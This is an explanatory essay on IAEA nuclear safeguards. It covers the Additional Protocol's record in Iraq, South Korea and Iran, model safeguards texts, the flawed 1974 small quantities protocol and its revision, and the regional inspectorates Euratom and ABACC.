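Iraq is also a reason not to cut inspections too far. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it planned a crash program to build one or two weapons from highly enriched uranium that was already under safeguards, according to The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998). A government can change its intentions quickly, and an old finding that it had no secret plants is a poor guide to what it will do with declared material. The IAEA therefore concentrates its checks on highly enriched uranium and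 separated plutonium, and cuts back elsewhere. This is sensible, but it makes a wrong broader conclusion more damaging, because inspectors would also be checking the spent fuel less often.

### Does it find hidden work?

An article in the IAEA's own bulletin argues that if inspectors had had the protocol's powers, Iraq could not have done most of its secret work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, because Iraq would have had to describe every building on the site and open any of them at short notice. But it could have lied about the buildings' use or moved the work to an undeclared site, which inspectors would have needed some reason to visit.

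South Korea's case is some evidence that requiring states to declare their nuclear activities can reveal hidden work. Its protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, while preparing its first declaration, the government told the IAEA that scientists had enriched a very small amount of uranium in 2000 without reporting it. The experiments did not amount to a weapons programme, and a government trying to hide one might not have been as open.

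Iran is a much harder test. It applied the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and provisionally from January 2016 until it stopped in February 2021. Iran's Permanent Mission of Iran (2020) in Vienna counted 33 complementary accesses in 2019 alone. Between 2019 and 2020, inspectors also used this power to visit three places that Iran had never declared, and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives its assessment of each:

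- Varamin was a pilot plant that processed uranium ore between 1999 and 2003. Most of its buildings had been gone since 2004, but samples from August 2020 still contained uranium particles.
- Turquzabad stored nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both. Satellite images showed people scraping the ground from November 2018. Samples taken three months later contained several types of uranium, including low-enriched uranium with traces of uranium-236.
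- Marivan was the site of explosive experiments in preparation for using neutron detectors. Iran later gave a possible explanation for the depleted uranium there, and the agency stopped treating the matter as outstanding.

The agency did not use complementary access at a fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had cleared and levelled it in 2003 and 2004. Inspectors judged that they would learn nothing from another visit.

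The IAEA waited far longer than 24 hours for access to Varamin and Marivan. In late January 2020 it asked to visit them on 28 and 30 January, according to its March report (IAEA, 2020). Iran refused. The IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) records Iran's position that it had no obligation to answer allegations about past activities. Kamalvandi (2020), in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Request from Islamic Republic of Iran*, also objected that the requests relied on fake documents supposedly obtained by Israeli spies.

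The Board passed a resolution in June urging Iran to comply. In August, Iran agreed in a joint statement with the IAEA (2020) to provide access "voluntarily", although the agency regarded access as an obligation. Inspectors reached the second site at the end of September (The Times of Israel, *UN nuclear watchdog inspects second site Iran had previously barred access to*). The two visits took place about seven and eight months late.

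In June 2025 the agency's Director General, Grossi, told the Board that all three places had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. He added in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the agency could not determine whether the material involved was still outside safeguards. According to a statement circulated by the IAEA, Iran replied that it had declared everything and that sabotage or a "malicious act" had contaminated the sites.

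The particles are strong evidence that undeclared uranium had been at these places, and they show how hard it is to clean up after nuclear work. They are weaker evidence that the protocol can catch a programme in time, because inspectors took the samples at Varamin about 17 years after the work there had ended. Inspectors also needed other information to know where to go, so the sampling confirmed an existing suspicion.

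Still, the power to visit mattered. Without the protocol, the IAEA would have had to seek special inspections, which publicly signal distrust of the state. With it, the IAEA could request complementary access through an ordinary procedure, and when Iran refused, the Board had something specific to object to.

The Iranian case provides less evidence about deterrence, because the main work at Varamin took place before Iran first applied the protocol. But the protocol did not lead Iran to disclose that work afterwards. The agency believes that containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad, and that Iran moved some of them to an unknown location in 2018, while it was applying the protocol.

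If inspectors found little cheating among states with protocols, that would not prove that the protocol deters it, because a government planning secret work has more reason to refuse a protocol than one with nothing to hide. North Korea and Syria had not signed a protocol by the end of 2025.

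## Standard texts, and the short version for states with little nuclear material

INFCIRC/153 and INFCIRC/540 are model texts whose wording the IAEA's Board has approved for use with any number of states. Neither text is binding in itself. Carlson and colleagues point out that INFCIRC/153 has no legal force and serves only as the basis for negotiating each state's agreement with the agency. A state takes on the duties in the text by concluding that agreement.

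The inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention are in an annex, so a state accepts them by ratifying the convention. The difference between an annex and a model also matters when governments want to change the rules, because the convention's parties can make technical changes to most of its annexes for everyone at once. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no party objects within 90 days, the change binds them all. If a party objects, the conference of all the parties decides.

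When the IAEA's Board changes a standard text, agreements already in force stay the same. The agency's older safeguards rules worked similarly. Under the 1968 version, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, agreements using earlier rules keep them unless all the states involved ask to switch.

### From model to agreement in force

A state normally goes through five steps:

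1. Its officials and the IAEA's staff adapt the model. They have little to settle beyond a few alternative clauses, such as who pays.
2. The Board approves the text and authorises the Director General to conclude it.
3. The Director General and a representative of the state sign it.
4. The state does whatever its constitution requires, which may include a vote in parliament.
5. The state tells the agency in writing that it has done so, and the agreement takes effect on the day the agency receives the notice.

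A state that needs no further approval at home can skip the last two steps and have the agreement take effect on signature.

Somalia completed the last steps in less than three weeks. According to the IAEA, it signed its safeguards agreement on 23 March 2026 and its Additional Protocol on 25 March, and both took effect on 10 April. Little remained to be done when it signed, because the Board had approved both texts in the year to June 2025 and the cabinet had already approved the agreement.

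Other states have used the same standard wording and taken much longer. The IAEA's *Amendment to Small Quantities Protocols* (2023) includes dates for three states whose texts the Board approved on 8 September 2009:

| State | Signature | In force | Time from Board approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 18 September 2009 | 18 September 2009 | 10 days |
| Congo | 13 April 2010 | 28 October 2011 | 2 years 1 month |
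| Vanuatu | 21 May 2013 | 21 May 2013 | 3 years 8 months |

Vanuatu took a long time to sign, while Congo signed within months but took another year and a half to bring its agreement into force. Djibouti, whose text the Board had approved that March, took one day short of five years to get from signature to entry into force. Using a model text spares a government most of the drafting, but a minister still has to sign the agreement and parliament still has to find time for it.

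### Writing the comprehensive text

The Safeguards Committee that wrote INFCIRC/153 began work in June 1970 and met about twice a week for nine months. The existing rules, written for individual facilities, were of limited help. The Board also asked the committee to work out who would pay.

The NPT gave the committee some guidance. Safeguards were not to hamper a country's economic or technological development, and the preamble favoured using instruments at "certain strategic points" to follow the flow of material. Both ideas became limits on routine inspections.

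Any IAEA member could take part in the drafting, so governments that expected inspectors in their own plants helped write the inspectors' terms. The Euratom countries had particular bargaining power because they were still withholding ratification. The agency got a text that industrial countries would accept, and countries that joined later inherited a compromise they had not negotiated.

The committee put the basic promises in Part I of the text and the procedures for carrying them out in Part II. This made it easy, a few years later, to offer states with little nuclear material an agreement that suspended most of Part II.

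### All the measures, or a selection

When the Board approved the model Additional Protocol in 1997, it asked the Director General to use the text as the standard for states with comprehensive agreements, so those states must accept all of its measures. The nuclear-weapon states and states outside the NPT could choose which measures to accept.

By mid-2025, the IAEA had 144 additional protocols in force, 138 of them with states that have comprehensive agreements. The other six are with the five nuclear-weapon states and India. India's protocol leaves out complementary access. The number of protocols in force is therefore a poor guide to what inspectors may do in these six countries.

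The all-or-nothing rule prevents governments from weakening the standard one exception at a time. If one government could strike out visits at two hours' notice, its neighbours would want the same. But a government that objects to a single measure has to refuse the whole protocol, and 45 states with comprehensive agreements had no protocol in force in mid-2025. We don't know how many of them would have accepted a shorter version.

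### Why use one text for everyone?

The most obvious advantage of a standard text is speed. The IAEA has about 180 comprehensive agreements. Without a model, its staff would have had to negotiate each one from scratch, and the Board would have had to study every clause for concessions. Kenya finished ten days after approval, which would hardly have been possible if the text had been unfamiliar to the Board.

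Equal treatment matters more to states with large nuclear industries. A company that makes reactor fuel will object less to inspectors if its foreign competitors are inspected on the same terms. A common text also makes the agency's annual findings easier to compare, because every state has the same duties. If one state had agreed to report its stocks monthly and another only every five years, a finding of "no diversion" would mean something different for each.

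The main objection to a standard text is that it makes little allowance for differences in risk between states. The agency has the same legal rights in a country with its own uranium and a history of concealment as in one with neither. The inspection limits in INFCIRC/153 do rise with the amount of nuclear material, and the agency can plan more checks where a state could make weapons material quickly.

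A mistake in a model agreement also spreads to every agreement that copies it. The older agreements for individual facilities were easier to improve. According to Carlson and colleagues, each could introduce a new measure that later agreements then adopted, which is how the use of seals and cameras spread. With a single model, improvements have to wait until the Board reopens the text, and even then they do not reach agreements already in force.

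The small quantities protocol is a good test of these arguments because it is a standard text that turned out to contain a serious mistake.

### The 1974 text

In 1974 the IAEA standardised the small quantities protocol, the attachment that suspends most safeguards procedures in states with little or no nuclear material. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024) explains that a state can have one if its material stays within the limits in paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153.

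These are the same limits that apply when a state asks to exempt material from safeguards, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, the one-kilogram limit applies to the weight multiplied by five times the square of the enrichment. A state could therefore hold up to 125 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent (125 × 5 × 0.04² = 1). Most of these amounts are well short of what a bomb requires. The exception is natural uranium, because the IAEA also counts ten tonnes of it as one significant quantity, though a state would need an enrichment plant or a reactor to use it.

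Under the 1974 text, the state still promises not to divert nuclear material to weapons. It must report certain imports and exports, and warn the agency before its stocks exceed the limits. It must also give six months' notice before it puts nuclear material into a reactor or another facility. But it doesn't have to submit an initial report on the material it already has, and the agency can't conduct inspections, even special ones.

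The agency had no way to check that a state qualified. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the agency accepted a state unless information cast doubt on its eligibility. The protocol suspended the report and inspections that would have produced such information. After accepting a state, the agency depended on it to say when it had exceeded the limits.

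This made more sense in 1974 than it does now. The agency then concentrated on checking declared material, so inspectors had almost nothing to do in a country with almost none. Sending them to Samoa would have wasted money, and Samoa would have had to find officials to fill in the forms. After the discoveries in Iraq in 1991, the agency also wanted assurance that states had no undeclared material, but the 1974 text ruled out looking for it.

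### The revision of 2005

In September 2005 the Board decided that the old text was a weakness in the safeguards system, and it approved a new one. The revised text changes four things:

- A state can't have a small quantities protocol if it has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one.
- The state must send an initial report on all its nuclear material.
- It must tell the agency as soon as it decides to build a facility.
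- Inspectors may carry out ad hoc and special inspections.

Routine inspections and much of the regular reporting remain suspended, so a small state still saves most of the work.

The Board could stop approving the old text for new agreements, but it could not change an existing protocol without the state's consent, because each protocol was part of an agreement between the IAEA and that state. The Board authorised the Director General to exchange letters with each state to amend its protocol. A state could also rescind its protocol, which brings the full comprehensive agreement into operation.

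The first letters went out in December 2005. The Holy See replied in six days and Palau in three months. By the end of 2010, 25 protocols had changed. In May 2023 the IAEA listed 87 protocols for amendment, of which 61 had changed. The change to Cameroon's had taken more than 13 years. In December 2016 Oman signed an agreement to amend its protocol, but the amendment took effect only in 2024.

The United States was also slow to amend its small quantities protocol, which covers its territories in the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone, so weak administration alone does not explain the delays. The agency wrote to Washington in December 2006, and the amendment took effect in July 2018. Nobody hurried, probably because governments give low priority to closing safeguards loopholes in places that pose no obvious risk.

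### Thirteen states without a finding

According to the IAEA, 86 states had a small quantities protocol with the revised text in operation on 30 June 2025, and 13 had one with the original text. More than half of all comprehensive agreements therefore use the short version. The agency's lists show no change to the protocols of 14 states, including these 13. Most of the 14 are small islands, but the group also includes Myanmar and Yemen.

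The total may have fallen since then. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) congratulates the states that amended their protocols in 2025 and urges the rest to follow. Australia's statement of 9 June 2026, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), does the same. Neither gives a number, but both confirm that the IAEA still draws no conclusions for states that have not amended their protocols.

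For 2023, the agency reached a conclusion for all 189 states where it applied safeguards. For 2024, it reached one for only 175 out of 190, and the IAEA says that the other 15 all had the old text. The number fell because the agency had stopped treating a lack of bad news as enough for a conclusion, not because the states had done anything new.

The agency gives two reasons. It has no sound basis for a conclusion without an initial report or a right to verify anything, and these states have had since 2005 to accept the change. The second reason is unrelated to evidence, since the agency knew as little about these countries in 2006 as in 2024. It seems to have tolerated the gap while states had a reasonable time to fix it, and then lost patience.

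An Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to more places, but it does not replace a missing initial report. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the agency drew a conclusion for 136 of them. The remaining state must therefore have been one of the 15.

Withholding the conclusion is a mild penalty, since no state loses a vote or a shipment of fuel because of it. But the finding is now more accurate, and it separates these states from those whose declarations inspectors can check. Under the earlier practice, a government with the old text got the same favorable conclusion as one that had let inspectors in.

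### Saudi Arabia

Unlike most of the states that kept the old text, Saudi Arabia had nuclear plans. The Board approved the Saudi agreement and small quantities protocol in June 2005, three months before deciding that the text was a weakness. Both took effect in January 2009, so wording that the Board had already given up for new agreements kept inspectors out.

Saudi Arabia went on to build a small research reactor in Riyadh and to plan nuclear power stations. On 8 September 2020 the IAEA wrote to 28 states, including Saudi Arabia, about changing their protocols. Eight had done so by May 2023. Saudi Arabia had not, but it rescinded its protocol in 2024, about 15 years after the protocol took effect. Jordan, which was also building a research reactor, had rescinded its own in April 2015, two months after a letter from the agency.

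The kingdom's position was lawful. The old text stops applying once nuclear material enters a reactor, and the Saudi reactor was still empty. Under the revised text, Saudi Arabia would have lost its exemption much earlier, when it decided to build the reactor. The agency would also have received an initial report and could have sent inspectors to check it.

No public evidence shows that Saudi Arabia hid nuclear material during those years, but the agency was in no position to find any.

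Under the 1974 text, a state qualified based on the size of its declared stocks, regardless of its wealth, plans or rivalries, so Saudi Arabia and Kiribati received the same exemption.

Saudi Arabia now has the full comprehensive agreement but still no Additional Protocol, and the nuclear agreement it signed with the United States in July does not require one, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026).

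### Correcting a mistake that everyone has copied

The small quantities protocol supports the objection that a standard text spreads mistakes. Dozens of agreements included the same flawed page, and some still do two decades after the Board identified the problem.

Separate negotiations might not have gone better, though. Small states would still have asked for light treatment, and the agency of the 1970s would probably have granted it in many wordings, which the Board would have had to correct separately. Because the protocols were nearly identical, one revised text could replace them all, and a willing government only had to answer a letter. The correction took so long because it depended on each state's consent, and a state that ignored the letter kept its exemption.

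An expiry date would have reversed this. Suppose the 1974 protocol had lapsed after ten years unless the state accepted whatever text the Board was then offering. A government that did nothing would have come under the full comprehensive agreement, with all the reports and inspections it had wanted to avoid. Governments might well have resisted such a clause in the main agreement, where it would have left them open to new demands every decade. The agency could have insisted on it more easily in the small quantities protocol, which was a favour to the state and so could come with a time limit.

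## Regional inspectors: Euratom and ABACC

In 28 non-nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA shares inspections with a second inspectorate. Euratom's inspectors, who work for the European Commission, cover 26 of them, all the EU members except France. The other two, Argentina and Brazil, have a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends inspectors from each country to check the other.

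Article III.1 of the NPT requires a state to have an agreement with the IAEA, so regional inspectors alone can't fulfill its duty under the treaty. Article III.4 allows states to conclude the agreement "individually or together with other States", so a group can negotiate one agreement and have its own inspectors do part of the work. The size of that part depends on what the IAEA still needs to check itself before it can conclude that nobody has diverted material.

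### Why Euratom's members wanted a joint agreement

When the NPT talks began, Euratom inspectors were already visiting its members' civil nuclear plants. A second set of visits would have meant more disruption for the operators. Separate IAEA agreements would also have subjected trade within Euratom's common market to export checks. If West Germany had had its own agreement, IAEA inspectors could have checked and sealed its fuel shipments to Belgium before they left. The joint agreement Euratom's members eventually got, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany* (1973), exempts transfers within the Community from these checks.

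Euratom's members also worried about fairness. France belonged to Euratom but had nuclear weapons, so the treaty would not oblige it to accept IAEA inspections. French companies could therefore avoid a burden that fell on their West German and Italian competitors. In 1967 Japan and Euratom's non-nuclear members opposed requiring safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. The negotiations led to a voluntary agreement, signed in November 1977, that lets the IAEA apply safeguards in the United States.

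The Soviet Union objected that Euratom would be inspecting itself. Its inspectors came from the countries they inspected, all of them NATO members, so their assurance that West Germany had diverted no nuclear material would not have satisfied Moscow. Even if the inspectors were competent, their governments might prefer to deal with a problem quietly. Countries outside Europe could also ask for the same privilege. Japan, which had no regional inspectorate, obtained similar terms for its national inspectorate in 1977.

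When Euratom's members signed the NPT, they announced that they would need a "verification agreement" with the IAEA that left their existing rights and obligations unchanged. The resulting compromise, INFCIRC/193, lets Euratom apply its own safeguards and has the IAEA verify Euratom's findings. The IAEA must take account of how effective Euratom's system is, but must also make independent measurements and observations. The IAEA's Board can still report a state to the Security Council, whatever Euratom has concluded.

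According to the IAEA, seven states and Euratom signed the agreement with it in Brussels on 5 April 1973, but the agreement didn't take effect until 21 February 1977. West Germany and the four other states that had delayed ratifying the NPT did so in May 1975. Even if the treaty's 18-month limit ran from that date, the agreement took effect more than three months late.

### Who does what at a fuel factory

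A protocol to INFCIRC/193 divides the work between the two inspectorates. At a German factory that makes reactor fuel, for example, it would go like this:

1. The operator describes the plant to the Commission on an agreed questionnaire. The two inspectorates study the answers together, and the IAEA checks the design on site in cooperation with Euratom.
2. The operator reports its stocks and shipments to the Commission, which keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA a report of the changes every month.
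3. Before an inspection, the Commission tells the IAEA how many items its inspectors will check and what they contain. The IAEA uses this to decide, on statistical grounds, whether it needs to be there.
4. If the IAEA attends, both teams inspect at the same time. IAEA inspectors watch Euratom's inspectors at work if that is enough for their purpose. They do their own checks where the technical arrangements provide for this, or where an unforeseen need is essential and urgent.
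5. Samples for both inspectorates come from the same randomly selected batches, and the inspectors normally take them together.
6. Afterwards the Commission sends the IAEA its working papers, or an inspection report if no IAEA inspector was present.

An IAEA inspector who only watches a measurement has to trust someone else's instrument, and a badly calibrated detector would give both inspectorates wrong readings. To reduce this risk, the inspectorates agree in advance how to check the measurement standards and how to choose items at random. Random selection also makes it harder for an operator to steer inspectors towards the drums that are in order.

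The protocol makes lighter IAEA inspection conditional on Euratom doing its share. For each plant, the two sides agree on an estimate of the inspection effort, which is normally the most the IAEA can use. This limit holds only while Euratom keeps supplying its reports and carrying out its agreed inspections. If the Commission halved its visits to the fuel factory, the IAEA could argue that the limit no longer applied. A liaison committee of the two bodies would then have to meet as soon as possible and could propose a new estimate.

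### From double work to partnership

The agreement required the two inspectorates to avoid unnecessary duplication, but they spent years arguing over how much the IAEA could leave to Euratom. Euratom wanted IAEA inspectors mainly to observe, while the IAEA wanted its own staff to take measurements. The European Commission (1979) described "lengthy and difficult discussions" that had produced some delicate compromises, such as "joint teams" from the two bodies. The Commission feared that updating the older technical rules would upset these compromises.

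Joint teams kept the IAEA involved in the measuring, but they often had two people doing one job. In April 1992 the IAEA and the Commission agreed on the New Partnership Approach, based on the principle of "one job, one person". The two organisations would send only one inspector for tasks that one could do for both, such as replacing a seal or servicing a camera. They would also share equipment, laboratories and training, but each would still draw its own conclusions. The IAEA had good reason to economise in western Europe, because its budget was barely growing and it had new work in Iraq, South Africa and the former Soviet Union.

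Euratom and the IAEA save money by sharing a camera, but a fault or tampering then affects both. The IAEA must therefore be able to confirm that the pictures it receives are genuine, even if a Euratom inspector installed the camera.

The Additional Protocol gave the IAEA more to do in the EU. Euratom's members signed it in September 1998, but it took effect only on 30 April 2004, the day before the ten new members joined. It took this long because a joint agreement can't take effect until every state in the group is ready.

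A joint system can change the rules for operators much faster, because a Commission regulation binds them directly. Regulation 2025/974 replaced Regulation 302/2005 on 6 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *New Euratom Safeguards Regulation* (2025). A 2022 evaluation had found that the old rules were becoming less effective as technology changed. The new rules reduce the burden on users of small amounts of nuclear material and require more electronic reporting. They also require the designers of some complex plants to plan for safeguards from the start, and they add forms for installations that the old rules did not provide for, such as deep underground repositories for nuclear waste.

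The change is still under way, and several annexes of the old regulation apply until 16 October 2028, according to *Accession to the European Union treaty*, a list of rules from VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator. But in a single decision, the Commission, with the member governments' approval, changed the rules for operators in 27 countries, whereas the IAEA needed each state's consent to correct the small quantities protocol.

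The regulation also covers France, which partly answers the old complaint about fairness. Euratom inspects French civil material, though the European Commission applies special procedures where installations or material may also serve defence needs. France has had its own agreement with Euratom and the IAEA since September 1981.

### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Unlike Euratom's members, who were defending inspections they already had, Argentina and Brazil had no system for inspecting each other. Both were outside the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. They had built facilities that could produce material for a bomb and refused to place all their nuclear activities under international safeguards. *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (Doyle 1999), a summary of a workshop with former officials from both countries and the United States, found little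 evidence that Argentina or Brazil ever firmly decided to build nuclear weapons. But both had claimed the right to carry out "peaceful" nuclear explosions for engineering work such as digging canals, and these explosions require much the same device as a bomb.

Argentina and Brazil were rivals, but each benefited from the other's refusal to join the treaty because neither was the only one refusing. Doyle describes how this shared opposition gradually turned into cooperation. In 1983 Argentina told Brazil about its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu before announcing it publicly, and in 1987 Brazil gave Argentina the same advance notice of its own enrichment work. Argentine officials visited the laboratory where the Brazilian navy had secretly researched enrichment and reprocessing. Brazil's president toured Pilcaniyeu, and Brazilian officials visited an Argentine pilot reprocessing plant. By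 then elected civilian governments had replaced the military in both countries, and they wanted more trade with each other.

In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. It banned all nuclear explosions, even peaceful ones, set up a common accounting system and created ABACC, modelled on Euratom, to run it. Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones, an arrangement that Doyle calls "neighbors watching neighbors". ABACC began work in July 1992, starting with plants that the IAEA did not inspect.

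These inspections did much to show that neither country wanted a bomb, but Doyle writes that they did not persuade the United States, Canada and Germany to lift their nuclear export controls. The suppliers understandably wanted closer integration with IAEA safeguards. A Brazilian inspector has good reason to notice if Argentina is cheating, but the two governments could also choose to tolerate the same activity in each other, much as they had once backed each other's refusal to join the NPT. Inspectors from outside the region would have no stake in such an understanding.

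### The four-party agreement

Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a joint safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/435, on 13 December 1991, and it took effect on 4 March 1994. The text, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), follows the Euratom agreement closely. ABACC collects reports from the two states, keeps the accounts, and sends the IAEA monthly updates and the reports of all its inspections under the agreement. The IAEA verifies ABACC's findings and makes its own measurements. But the agreement's rules for coordinating inspections omit the Euratom clause that requires IAEA inspectors to rely on observation wherever they can.

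The four-party agreement covers nuclear material in "all nuclear activities", while INFCIRC/153 and the Euratom agreement cover only peaceful ones. The difference matters because Brazil has long planned to build a nuclear-powered submarine. INFCIRC/153, the standard text, suspends safeguards on submarine fuel. In Argentina and Brazil, "special procedures" would apply instead, and normal safeguards would resume once the fuel went back to another use. The practical difference may be small, because both texts require the state to tell the IAEA the quantity and composition of the material, and neither lets inspectors learn classified details of the vessel. Kassenova (2016), in *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards*, pointed out that there was no precedent for safeguarding a submarine programme in a state without nuclear weapons.

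After joining the NPT, Argentina and Brazil each exchanged letters with the IAEA to confirm that their 1991 safeguards agreement also met their obligations under Article III of the treaty. According to the IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991 Between the Republic of Argentina*, Argentina's exchange was published in August 1997. The IAEA Board approved Brazil's exchange on 20 September 1999, a year after Brazil joined the treaty.

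Brazil's letters also made the inspections harder to end. According to the IAEA's *INFCIRC/435/Mod.3*, the agreement applies as long as Brazil remains a party to at least one of the NPT, the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty and the bilateral accord with Argentina. A standard comprehensive agreement lasts only as long as the state stays in the NPT, so a state can end inspections by leaving that treaty, while Brazil would have to leave all three.

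### A small agency with borrowed inspectors

In 2025 ABACC's 98 inspectors carried out 119 inspections and collected 45 samples. The agency had 75 facilities under safeguards and 45 surveillance cameras installed. It tracked 4,780 significant quantities of nuclear material, though neither Argentina nor Brazil is known to hold stocks of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium that it could quickly turn into weapons.

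ABACC's numbers have changed little in a decade. In 2015 it had 102 inspectors and carried out 110 inspections, which took 806 inspector-days, or about seven per inspection. Its permanent staff was only about 20, because the inspectors are mostly specialists who work elsewhere in the two countries' nuclear sectors. During a mission they answer to ABACC and may not take instructions from their own governments.

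This arrangement gives a small agency access to people who know how a reactor or an enrichment plant works, but the agency has to keep training them as inspectors. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists a general safeguards course for Brazilian inspectors, a course on seals and cameras for Argentine ones, and a workshop on inspecting fuel factories in both countries. In December 2025 ABACC trained six of its inspectors alongside six from the IAEA in the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants. Brazil's navy helped run the course, even though the inspectors check technology that the navy developed and wants to keep secret.

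### When can the IAEA rely on a regional body?

Euratom and ABACC can save the IAEA work only if their inspections are good enough for it to build on. That depends on their legal powers, their independence, the data they share and how freely the IAEA can check the results.

| Requirement | Euratom | ABACC |
|---|---|---|
| Power to insist on access and correct breaches | Strong: EU law binds operators, the Commission can impose sanctions and a court can order an inspection | Weaker: the two governments have agreed to inspections, but no court stands above them |
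| Independence from those it inspects | Good: the inspectors are Commission officials paid from the EU budget | Mixed: the inspectors come from the two nuclear sectors but check the other country, and the two governments provide the money |
| Data for the IAEA | Monthly accounts, plus working papers or inspection reports | Monthly accounts and all inspection reports |
| The IAEA's right to verify | Own measurements, but observation where that is enough | Own measurements, coordinated with ABACC |

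Euratom's legal powers go well beyond the IAEA's. Its inspectors are entitled to access at all times to the places, data and people involved with safeguarded material, not just to agreed strategic points. Under the Euratom Treaty, the Commission can withdraw nuclear material from a company that breaks the rules, or place the company under outside management for up to four months. These powers work best against a careless or dishonest operator. A government that had decided to build a bomb would already be defying EU law, and a court order might not stop it.

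Funding is a weak point for ABACC. Merke writes in *Argentina in a Changing Nuclear Order* that the agency survived on Argentina's payments alone between 2014 and 2015, because Brazil did not contribute its share until June 2015. He attributes this to recession and budget cuts in Brazil rather than hostility to ABACC. Still, an inspectorate funded by two governments can lose much of its income when one runs short of money, and a government that did want to weaken inspections could use budget cuts as an excuse.

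Euratom and ABACC share data with the IAEA but not with the public. Each agreement forbids the IAEA to publish what it learns from safeguards, and the IAEA can publish even a summary of the material in a country only if the states concerned consent. Other governments therefore can't check the regional inspectors' figures and have to rely on the IAEA's conclusion.

This makes the IAEA's own right to verify the most important of the four requirements, because it limits the damage if the regional body falls short on the others. If ABACC ran out of money and cancelled inspections, the agreed estimates of inspection effort would no longer hold, and the IAEA could seek to carry out more inspections itself. Without that right, other countries would again have to trust the neighbours' word, which satisfied neither the Soviet Union in 1967 nor the nuclear suppliers in 1991.

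### Can ABACC replace the Additional Protocol?

Argentina and Brazil have resisted the Additional Protocol, and by mid-2025 neither had one in force. In talks on rules for nuclear exports, they argued that ABACC's inspections should be enough without it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for regional arrangements in 2011, and Brazil's foreign ministry described this as recognition of "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol".

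Critics saw the exception as a temporary concession. Kassenova quotes three, David Jonas, John Carlson and Richard Goorevich, who thought it reflected a hope that both countries would eventually conclude protocols or at least adopt their key elements.

The critics have a strong case about the limits of what inspectors can do. ABACC checks the material that the two governments declare. If Brazil built a secret enrichment plant, the plant would not appear on ABACC's list of facilities, and Argentine inspectors would have no equivalent of the protocol's right to seek access at 24 hours' notice. Kassenova suggests that ABACC could also verify that there is no undeclared material or activity, which would go beyond its original mandate.

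Supporters of the existing system reply that it has worked. In 2016 Grupo Convergencia, a group of Argentine academics and security specialists, warned that signing the protocol without Brazil would end arrangements that had kept both countries' nuclear energy peaceful for 25 years. Others add that neighbours whose scientists regularly visit each other's plants are likely to know more than a distant agency, and that searching for hidden work would replace trust with suspicion. Merke also reports an Argentine objection that the protocol puts another burden on states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers keep their weapons.

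These are good reasons to keep ABACC, and the openness between the two countries makes a secret programme in either unlikely. But these reasons do not show that ABACC's inspections are equivalent to the protocol. Without a protocol, neither country can receive the IAEA's broader conclusion. Euratom's members accepted the protocol even though their regional inspectorate was older than ABACC and had stronger legal powers. ABACC could look for undeclared work in the IAEA's place, but Argentina and Brazil would then have to let each other into places they have so far declined to open to the IAEA. The IAEA would also need to be able to check ABACC's findings.

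The joint system gives each country some influence over whether the other signs the protocol. Argentina exports reactors and has more to gain commercially from signing. Kassenova reports that key advisers to Mauricio Macri, who became president in 2015, thought signing would serve the country's interests. But Merke argues that signing without Brazil would be a mistake from which Argentina would struggle to recover. Argentina did not sign, so Brazil, the more reluctant partner, in effect set the standard for both.

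## Is the Additional Protocol part of what treaty members owe?

Brazil has joined the NPT and has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, but it declines the Additional Protocol. Governments disagree about whether such a state has done everything the treaty requires. The European Union and several other mostly Western states come close to saying it has not. Brazil regards the protocol as voluntary, as do Egypt and many other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries. Brazil and Egypt have the better legal case on the texts agreed so far, but they still owe inspectors more than accurate accounts of declared material.

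### From Article III to the protocol

The argument that members owe the protocol runs as follows:

1. Article III.1 requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards for "verification of the fulfilment of its obligations" under the treaty.
2. The main obligation is not to make nuclear weapons, and a state could break it with material it never declared. Safeguards must therefore check that a declaration is complete as well as correct.
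3. A comprehensive agreement alone gives inspectors too little information and access to check this.
4. A state with only that agreement has therefore not accepted the safeguards that Article III requires, and it must conclude the protocol as well.

The claim about completeness has wide support. In a 2024 resolution, the IAEA's General Conference noted that comprehensive agreements should let the agency verify the "correctness and completeness" of declarations. The discoveries in Iraq are good evidence that a comprehensive agreement alone is not enough to verify completeness. The IAEA writes in a booklet that states "should have in force an additional protocol" if the agency is to ensure that nothing is undeclared.

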